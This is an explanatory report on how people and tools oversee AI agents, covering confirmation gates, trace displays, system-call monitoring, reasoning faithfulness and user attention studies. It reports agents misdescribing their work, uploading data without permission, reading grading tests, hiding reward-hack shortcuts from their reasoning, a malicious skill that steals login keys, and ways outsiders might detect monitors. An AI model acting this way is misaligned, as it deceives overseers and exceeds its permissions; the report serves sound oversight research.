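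In practice, the misses probably aren't independent. An agent that misreads the instruction at the start may treat every later payment as already approved. In the extreme case, it would catch all ten stops in 92% of runs and none in the other 8%, which still averages 0.8 misses per run. At the other extreme, no run would have more than one miss, and only 20% of runs would have none. With a recall of 92%, the share of runs without a miss could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 92%.

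The chance of a missed stop also depends on the type of step. An agent that always asks before payments could make ten purchases without missing a stop, but in a category with 80% recall, it would stop before all ten actions only 11% of the time. A second reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots. If an ambiguous message from the user leads the agent to think it has permission, the reviewer may well think so too.

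Failing to ask for confirmation at a critical step does no damage if the step was correct anyway. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Operator's 92% recall, the share of critical steps at which it asks, would give roughly that reduction under two assumptions: mistakes are no more common at the steps where it fails to ask, and users reject every wrong action they see. Both assumptions are generous, the first because an agent that misunderstands a step is more likely both to get it wrong and to fail to ask.

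### Hard cases

Some harm comes from many steps that are each too small to stop for. If a running club's agent orders the wrong shoes for twenty members and each return costs $10, the club loses $200 and someone has to send back twenty parcels. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale whose top level covers sequences of actions, but only those that become steadily more severe, such as leaking data and then deleting it. The shoe orders wouldn't reach that level because they are all equally severe.

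*POLAR* (2026) comes closer by calculating a cumulative loss. An action with an exact inverse scores its full weight, *w*. If someone can only compensate for the action, it scores *w* × (1 − loss), and an irreversible action scores zero. With a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.1 for the return fee, each shoe order would score 0.9. That looks harmless for a single order, but the system adds up the losses across the sequence.

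The harmful step may also happen outside the browser the user is watching, in a terminal or through an API. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI addressed part of this problem by limiting the terminal's internet access to downloading images, certain datasets and related information. This restriction reduced the need to identify dangerous network requests, but it would be too limiting for many coding agents.

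A reviewer that can see a command may still miss its effects. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed it, and the tool also overwrote a source file. In another case, a database command also deleted three tables. The user had asked for both commands, so checking them against the request didn't help. The paper's alternative is to run each command in a sandbox and give the reviewer a report of its effects. These reports contained enough evidence to block both commands. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

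A step can also be critical only to someone other than the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to reserve tables at five restaurants and cancel four of the bookings an hour before dinner. The user can reverse each booking at no cost, but four restaurants may be left with empty tables. OpenAI's criteria include harm to others, and *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* considers whether an action affects another party. Anthropic's default rules for Claude Code block some changes to shared resources, including jobs that the agent didn't create. But an approval gate still leaves the decision to the user, who wants the tables and has little reason to say no.

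## What the user is shown during a run

Users can judge an agent's steps only from what the product displays, whether they are approving a payment or watching the agent shop. The display can include five layers of information, each with its own gaps.

| Layer | In the shoe run | What produces it | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen image | The product page with size 42 selected | The browser | Anything the agent does outside that window |
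| Narration | "I found three pairs under $120" | The model | Whatever the model doesn't mention |
| Written reasoning | "The first pair is out of stock, so try the second" | The model, though the platform may summarise or hide it | Influences the model doesn't write down, and details that a summary drops |
| Tool calls | Open this address, click this button | The model makes the request and the agent's software records it | What a program does once the agent has started it |
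| System activity | A program opens a file or connects to the shop | The operating system | The purpose of the action, and events on other companies' computers |

The browser draws the screen image, so the image's accuracy doesn't depend on the model. But the page may not change while the agent uses a connector or a terminal.

Narration is the easiest layer to read, but it depends entirely on the model's account. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' plans and their reports on their own work with the log of tool calls. The reports covered only a small share of the actions, and that share was about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the work. A short report is therefore not a sign of trouble, and it is reasonable because few people want to read about every page an agent opened. More worryingly, when agents departed from their plans, their reports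 shifted towards what they had planned. For example, an agent that meant to compare five shops and reached only three might report a comparison of five. One of the paper's two automated measurements failed a check against hand coding, so its results need some caution.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can complete its task and still misdescribe what it observed or what a file contains.

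### What the thirty agents show

Products differ in how many of these layers they display. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents in the Index showed detailed traces of their actions along with their reasoning. Another 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. The other 14 fell into neither group, and for many enterprise agents it was unclear from the public documentation whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

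The two groups don't cover every combination. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry describes "Visible (albeit summarized) CoT" (chain of thought) and a list of tasks in progress, but doesn't assign Claude Code to either group. According to the entry, the agent also asks permission to run commands and edit files, so a user could see those actions in detail when approving them. A model now handles many of these approvals, so the user has fewer chances to see those details.

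Claude Code's display may also have become less detailed since then. 2026-aihackers' *ultrathink ultraquiet claude shortens output*, an anonymous blog post, criticizes newer versions for showing less of the reasoning and tool activity by default, although users can expand the details. The post suggests using Git, a program that tracks changes to code, to list the changed files. This is only one developer's account, but the suggestion is sensible because Git compares the files themselves rather than relying on the agent's description.

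### What the agent's own record leaves out

A full list of tool calls can still omit some of what an agent did. When an agent runs a script (a small program) with a single command, the trace contains the command and any text the script returned, but not the files the script opened or the websites it contacted.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a malicious "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. The skill tells the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes some data. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an unknown server before doing the expected job, but the trace shows only one successful tool call.

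Agents can also do unwanted things when no attacker is involved. Bühler and colleagues describe two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent had already found the correct data but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site, without permission, to get a web address it could cite. In the other, several agents had to build a spreadsheet using only local files. When a fault kept them from reading each other's files, they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. Neither upload would have been visible in the finished work.

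AgentSpy records a run from outside the agent:

1. It starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and installs what the task needs.
2. Just before the agent begins, it starts recording network traffic and system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.
3. The agent works as usual. The recording covers every program it starts, including programs started by other programs.
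4. After the run, AgentSpy reduces the log to three lists, with counts: the commands run, the files read or written and the hosts (other computers) contacted.

Fixed rules produce these lists, so the same log always gives the same result, whereas a language model can interpret the same trace differently each time. The lists also contain much more detail than the trace. In one run, the agent wrote code to check a bibliography. The trace recorded this as one action, but the system log contained 35 connections to Crossref, a database of academic publications, to look up seven titles.

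To compare two runs, AgentSpy converts each count into a share of its list. If *p* is an item's share in run *a* and *q* its share in run *b*, then:

similarity = Σ min(*p*, *q*) / Σ max(*p*, *q*)

Suppose one run makes three quarters of its connections to Crossref and a quarter to Bing, while another splits them evenly between the two. The similarity of their hosts is (½ + ¼) / (¾ + ½), or 0.6. AgentSpy averages the results for the three lists.

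Bühler and colleagues ran Codex on 77 tasks with three different models, three times each. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of the same task were more similar to each other than sets that included runs of another task. The similarity measure therefore reflects something about how the agent worked, and a developer can use it to find a run that went differently from the others.

The researchers then looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test, and found behavior that a check of the result alone would have missed. In 16 combinations (18%), the agent did things unrelated to the task. In six of these, all with the same DeepSeek model, it had read the tests used for grading. In 15 combinations (17%), some of them among the same 16, the agent had reached the right result without using the guidance that developers had supplied.

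The 18% probably overstates how often a user would object. Bühler and colleagues counted a combination if any of its three runs included unrelated activity. One of their examples is an agent that searched DuckDuckGo while checking whether citations were genuine, a search many users would welcome. The rate also varied by model, from 2 of 40 combinations for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 11 of 27 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

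AgentSpy can also raise alerts when a system call breaks a rule, such as a ban on reading private keys. Bühler and colleagues tested this on one attack from each of five categories, with five runs per attack. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those. It raised no false alerts in the other seven runs or in 25 runs without the malicious instructions. All four misses involved the same attack, which AgentSpy never detected. That attack changed a setting in the agent's own working folder and would have caused harm only later. AgentSpy's recall was therefore 78%, but five attacks are too few to show how it would do against others.

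For most users, AgentSpy can't replace a live display because it produces its report after the run and requires control of the computer on which the agent works. A developer could meet that requirement with Codex, but someone using ChatGPT's cloud browser could not. System activity can also be hard to interpret. In the shoe run, AgentSpy's lists would include a connection to the shop but not the shoe size. AgentSight, a similar tool, partly addresses this by linking system activity to the agent's exchanges with its model, which helps a developer work out why a program ran.

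### A live display of personal data

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) introduces a display that users can run themselves. The display tracks what happens to their personal data during an agent's run and compares this with a privacy policy.

AudAgent shows the run live on a browser page and highlights any violations of the company's privacy policy. Before the run, several language models read the policy separately, and AudAgent combines their interpretations into a list by majority vote. For each type of data, the list specifies when the company collects it, why the company uses it, who else receives it and how long the company keeps it. During the run, software on the user's device looks for sensitive data in what the agent receives and sends, and AudAgent checks each use against the list.

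Suppose the shoe agent's policy allows it to give the user's home address only to the shop that delivers the order. If the agent also sent the address to a price-comparison service, AudAgent could highlight the transfer, even though the screen image might show nothing unusual.

AudAgent can also block an action, which is useful because an agent could follow its privacy policy and still do something the user would want to stop. Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers. They also found that many agents, including ones that used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, didn't refuse to process such numbers through other companies' tools.

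AudAgent is designed for agents whose controlling software runs on the user's device, even if the model itself is in the cloud. This includes agents that people build with open frameworks such as Microsoft's AutoGen, but not agents that run entirely on a platform's computers. AudAgent also can't follow data after it leaves the device. If a company's policy is to delete data after 30 days, the user still has to trust the company to do so.

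### Whether to trust the reasoning on display

None of these tools can show a user why the agent chose one pair of shoes over another. Experiments have repeatedly found important influences missing from the written reasoning, even though it seems to explain the choice.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. If the shoe agent behaved similarly, a "bestseller" label might sway its choice while its reasoning discussed only cushioning.

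Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Exame also reports a reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. But this does little to help a user who wants to know about the label.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of a decision, so a reader could not have predicted the model's action from it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes reasoning models as more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

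*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that were told to stay faithful to a source text. With texts it calls "opposing sources", GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the text without mentioning this in its reasoning. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning traces, the model justified the departure, for example by calling the source misinformation. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81.3%. The paper describes Claude's pattern as especially dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible to a monitor that hasn't seen the original instruction. Users wrote the instruction, so they could notice from the reasoning that Claude wasn't following it, but GPT-4o's reasoning would give them no warning. These are older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

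Training can also make reasoning less informative. In one training run, Google penalised the model for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) use this case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise models' written reasoning.

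According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng's *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so users can't infer from it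 how often a released Gemini model hides shortcuts.

Reading the reasoning can still be worthwhile. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, a model that was supposed to fix some code wrote that a genuine solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the tests. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This makes deliberate deception less likely, though a model can omit something without intending to deceive. Cheng points out that Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's. However, thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google still considers monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques.

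But seeing more reasoning doesn't always help the reader. Exame reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. Plausible explanations may have made bad actions look acceptable, which could happen to a human reader too. In other tests, monitors that read the reasoning found problems they had missed when they saw only the actions.

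Reasoning is therefore more useful when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10 of 100 runs and never mentions one it didn't take. The reasoning would look clean in all 90 honest runs and in some of the other 10:

| Shortcuts the agent doesn't mention | Runs with clean reasoning | Share of those with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (Google's run, at the start) | 91.1 | 1.2% |
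| 36.4% (Google's run, at the end) | 93.6 | 3.9% |
| 75% (as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hints) | 97.5 | 7.7% |

Clean reasoning lowers the risk from 10% in every case, but only slightly at the highest omission rate. Users have no way to learn the omission rate of the agent they are using.

### Why companies summarise reasoning

One reason to hide the full reasoning is to keep competitors from using it for distillation, which means training their own model on another model's outputs. Detailed reasoning is useful training material. *Why Hiding Chain-of-Thought Alone Doesn’t Stop Distillation Attacks* (Smirnov, 2026) treats hiding it as a defence that is insufficient on its own.

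A summary is also easier to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites research in which people found action traces cumbersome to check and developers relied on summaries and spot checks. A user shopping for shoes may prefer one sentence about each pair to several pages of reasoning.

The strongest reason to show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning is safety. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI didn't want to train the model to write reasoning that users would find acceptable, since this could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but it also didn't want to show users reasoning that might be unacceptable. A summary lets a company improve what users read without changing the original reasoning. Google's accident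 supports this argument because it shows what can happen when training puts pressure on the reasoning itself.

The disadvantage is that users and outsiders have to trust the summary. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, so the customer gets a record of actions but no explanation. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily required even the UK institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Companies could give the full reasoning to selected auditors but not the public, which would address most of the concerns about copying.

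### Did the user see what happened?

Someone who watched the whole shoe run might say: "I saw the run, so I saw what happened." This is true only if four premises hold:

1. **The display included every action.** This may fail if the agent uses a terminal or a connector while the user sees only the browser.
2. **The display was accurate.** A screen image usually meets this condition. Narration and summaries may not.
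3. **The actions had no important effects that the display left out.** A script can upload a file while the trace contains only the command that started it. A shop can also cancel an order after the run has ended.
4. **The user noticed and understood what was on display.** Even a perfect display can't guarantee this.

Adding layers helps with the first three. Tool calls show actions outside the browser, and system activity shows what a script did. But no display on the user's side can cover what happens inside the shop's own systems. Each layer also gives the user more to read, and a complete live record could easily be too long for anyone to follow.

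A user doesn't need to see everything to catch a mistake. If an agent chooses the wrong shoe size, the size appears on the product page and again at checkout, even if the agent's reasoning leaves it out. In OpenAI's early test of Operator, all five of the more serious errors involved details that could appear on the screen, so a user who was watching had a chance to catch each one without access to tool calls or system logs.

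That test favours showing the screen, though, because Operator worked through a browser. A live browser view and an accurate checkout page may be enough to monitor a shoe purchase. If an agent had access to private files, the user would also need to know which files it opened and where it sent them.

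## Whether the user is watching

A mistake can be plainly visible on the screen while the user is looking at something else. To stop the agent from buying the wrong shoes, the user needs four things:

- **Presence:** they are at the device while the agent works.
- **Attention:** they are looking at the agent's steps and not at a video in another window.
- **Understanding:** they realise that the UK 9 in the basket is too big for someone who wears a European 42.
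- **Time to intervene:** they can stop the agent before it pays.

Watch mode paused when the user became inactive or left the page, so it checked only whether the user was present. Someone who scrolled now and then while talking on the phone could have kept it running.

### What activity on a page reveals

Activity is a poor measure of attention, partly because careful readers often sit still. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, so participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

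Participants spent 62% of their time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking. A product that treats a long pause as absence could therefore interrupt some of its most careful users. This is only indirect evidence about watch mode, because people type more when they write code than when they watch a browser. Mouse movement also didn't differ between the two groups of tasks.

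Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing data, but neither reliably distinguished the defects they fixed from the ones they missed. Even if a platform tracked its users' eyes, it would be hard to show an outsider that they had checked the agent's work.

### How often people watch

Developers who use agents at work seem to rarely watch them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asking what they did before, during and after a run. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

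Participants put more effort into instructing the agent, planning with it and reviewing its output than into watching it work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning during a run, and those who looked usually skimmed. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long or a conversation with too many turns. One developer noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent started doing things he hadn't asked for.

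Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers rarely watched because they split their work into small tasks. The agent finished each one quickly, so a glance or a review of the result seemed enough. They didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't justify ignoring an agent that works for hours. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the participants' habits may not be typical.

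Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. This need not conflict with the interviews at Microsoft, since someone can step in when necessary without watching throughout. In the same group, 52.3% said they checked the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

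Almost half (47.7%) wanted more transparency about what the agent was doing, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record or audit log. But 42.1% said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by information. Users might therefore not read a more detailed live display, but a record could still be useful later if something went wrong.

These are all users' descriptions of their own behavior. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy has data on what people did in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds.

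Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. This figure doesn't show how many turns they watched, since a user may watch a whole turn and find nothing to correct.

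Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The figures predate Anthropic's decision to make automatic review the default, so users probably approve fewer actions by hand now.

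There is less evidence about people who use browser agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues gave one to 12 employees of a large technology firm. Eight wanted to leave it running while they did something else, largely because it was slow.

### From "present" to "would have caught it"

A company might argue that a person was present during a run and so would have caught any serious mistake. This assumes that the person was paying attention, would have recognised the mistake and could have stopped it in time.

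In Anthropic's test of approval requests, people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, even though every tester was present to answer the request. A click on "approve" therefore isn't good evidence that someone would have caught a mistake.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup closer to watch mode. Dark patterns are manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator doing another eight. They could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

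The tasks covered 16 dark patterns. People supervising Operator avoided ten of them more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. Only about 11 people supervised each task, so small differences mean little, but the overall improvement is still encouraging.

Operator itself probably accounts for some of the improvement. In an earlier phase with the same websites, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs avoided those 11 at least 91% of the time. For the other five, the rate ranged from 25% for forced registration to 82% for trick questions. Participants still did better on four of these five than when they worked alone, but they avoided three of them no more than half the time.

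### Attention

Supervising an agent can narrow what a person notices. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants reported noticing fewer dark patterns when they supervised Operator than when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted its choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised they might be too small.

They still avoided more of the manipulation because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. A user can therefore prevent harm without recognizing its cause, but only when the agent's behavior looks odd.

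Two older lines of research help explain why attention fails. The first concerns vigilance decline, people's tendency to miss more the longer they watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour.

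Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking other information. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which people monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

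Anthropic's approval test shows a similar decline with modern agents. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Answering repeated requests also differs from waiting for a pointer to jump, so the decline could reflect habit more than tiredness.

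In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Time pressure also made people more likely to approve requests and move on. A developer with three hours to deliver some work said he would let the agent generate it, test whether it worked and ship it without reading anything.

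However, about three quarters of respondents said they looked more carefully at risky requests, meaning those to write or delete data or to gain extra privileges. People may therefore be more alert at critical steps than an average over all requests suggests, if they recognise which steps are critical.

A visible failure may also restore attention, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which the agent's code failed the supplied checks and a comment explained why. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true effect may be much smaller.

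### Understanding

Attentive users can still check the wrong thing. In one of the tasks set by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, although that sounds like a sensible check. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

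The researchers traced how far participants got with each of the 71 hidden defects:

| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code had a hidden defect | 71 | – |
| The user checked a relevant requirement | 40 | 56% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The user recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The user fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means, which brings the total to 28. The largest loss came at the start. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but in 23 tasks they did only general checks, such as asking the agent whether its own code was right. The later stages each had a success rate of nearly 90%, but their combined rate was about 66% (0.88 × 0.86 × 0.87), so about a third of the users who started in the right place didn't finish.

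Participants didn't seem to know when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a user's statement that "I checked it and it was fine" is weak evidence that it was. The share of defects fixed also depended heavily on the task. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another.

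Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found similar problems with their browser agent. Participants could edit its plan, watch it live and take over, but they ran three tasks at once, as people might in practice. When the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Only one of nine pizza orders went wrong. In that order, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

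Better displays can make a run easier to follow. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a program of the same name that sorts an agent's work into timelines, files and messages. Eight participants each answered questions about two finished runs, one shown in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from one participant who scored 50% with the existing dashboard, where the other seven averaged about 84%.

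The AgentGUI sample was small and fairly uniform, and nobody supervised a live run. The questions also told participants what to look for, whereas a user watching the shoe run has to notice an error unprompted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had another 12 people look for errors using a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These participants found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display.

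### Time to intervene

A user who recognises a mistake may still be too late to stop it. Eight of the 22 participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. They were watching a recording they could pause. In a live run, the agent might have finished before they found the right button.

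Stopping the agent doesn't always put it back on course either. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found correcting an agent during a run inefficient and unreliable. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This works for code, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

An approval gate solves the timing problem because the agent waits for the user to respond. Participants in the recorded Operator runs almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. But the user still has to recognise what is wrong with the action.

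Live watching also lets users step in based on what they want, without having to find a hidden error, and these tests of planted errors don't measure that advantage. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who stepped in when they saw the agent act against a preference they hadn't known they had. Someone buying toothpaste, for example, might not think to name a brand until the agent picks the wrong one. Other users took over before an action they couldn't undo, especially if the agent had already failed at the task.

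### Supervising selectively

The best counterargument is that users can supervise an agent well without watching it constantly. An experienced user can set limits, agree on a plan with the agent, let it work and review the result. Anthropic argues that users need to be in a position to intervene when it matters, and its finding that experienced users interrupt more often is consistent with this.

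Users also seem to examine some decisions more closely than others. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. In its advice on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says that users tend to care most about the overall strategy. The 39% rejection rate shows that users aren't just approving plans automatically, but the comparison doesn't prove that they review plans better than individual requests, because a plan gives them more to disagree with and most individual commands are harmless.

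Reviewing the result can be thorough too. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Others treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, or passing tests as proof that the code worked. But agents don't always follow their plans, and all the hidden defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the supplied checks. These shortcuts save time on ordinary work but miss the mistakes a reviewer most needs to find.

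The type of experience also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and fixing hidden defects, but programming skill did help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, knowing about running shoes may help a user supervise the purchase more than having used a shopping agent a hundred times.

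Users may improve if they learn what they missed. Participants in the same experiment saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They chose better what to check, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement could come from practice. In everyday use, nobody tells users which errors they missed.

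Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves in advance blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than approving each action or leaving the review to a model did. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them during the run, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

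Selective supervision works best when the user knows the subject and can still undo the result, as a developer can by discarding a bad change before anyone uses it. A user who reviews an email after the agent has sent it can apologise for any mistakes but cannot undo the sending.

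## What an outsider can learn by testing an agent

An outsider is anyone who controls neither the platform nor the business deploying the agent. Users know whether they watched their own runs, but outsiders usually know nothing about a run that someone else started. They can still read the documentation, watch a demo, open an account, stage a test to see whether a monitor reacts, or look at a live view that someone shares with them. How much they learn depends on which of the five claims about monitoring they want to check.

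### Evidence for each claim

A company's documentation, if it exists, is usually enough to show that a product offers monitoring. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields in the AI Agent Index. A demo can fill some of the gaps because it shows a feature working at least once, but the company picks the run and can prepare the website and settings in advance.

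An outsider needs an account to find out whether monitoring is switched on, and the settings and a trial run only show how the product works for that account. In Enterprise workspaces, for example, ChatGPT agent was off until the workspace owner enabled it, and owners could ask OpenAI to block particular websites. Someone testing with a personal subscription would not have seen either of these controls.

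The best evidence that monitoring was active during a particular run is a visible reaction, such as a pause or a warning. A shared live view can also help. Someone with a link to a session in Cloudflare's Browser Run can confirm that the display works while they are watching, but can't tell whether an automated monitor is checking the same steps. The developer also chose which run to share.

Outsiders can be sure that someone watched an agent's run only if they watched it themselves. For other people's runs, the closest substitute is a rule like the one in watch mode, which shows only that a user was active.

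To test whether a monitor would catch a problem, an outsider has to create one. Some of the outside testers OpenAI recruited for Operator built mock websites, databases and emails so they could try attacks without harming anyone. Someone without OpenAI's help could set up a small online shoe shop, post a product review containing a hidden instruction to buy a second pair, and see whether anything stops the order. A single catch proves little about the next attempt. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of similar problems, the tester would need 29 catches in a row (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). OpenAI cautioned that its testers may not have found the worst real-world risks, because they had to avoid causing real harm.

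### Monitors that only record

Staged tests can reveal some monitors but not others. The argument goes like this:

1. An outsider without special access sees only the agent's outward behavior: what it displays, what it does on websites and when it pauses.
2. A monitor that only records doesn't change this behavior.
3. The outsider therefore sees the same thing whether or not such a monitor is running, and more tests won't help.
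4. A monitor that intervenes does change the agent's behavior, but only when it intervenes.
5. An outsider can therefore detect an intervening monitor, but only in a run where something sets it off.

Some monitors only record. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters that businesses can add to AI products they build on Amazon's cloud. A business can set a filter to block harmful content or, for sensitive information, to mask it. It can also choose "detect", which makes the filter take no action and only report its findings in a trace that the business can read. The business's customers get the same replies they would get with no filter.

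### Could delays give a monitor away?

The second premise may be too strong, because checking a step takes time. Suppose a monitor adds half a second to each step, and step times have a standard deviation of five seconds. Comparing about 1,600 monitored steps with 1,600 unmonitored ones would detect the difference roughly 80% of the time. At 50 steps per run, that is only 32 runs of each kind.

Outsiders can't switch the monitor off, so they don't know how fast the agent would be without it. If the agent suddenly slows down, the company may have added a monitor, but it may also have changed the model or run short of computing power.

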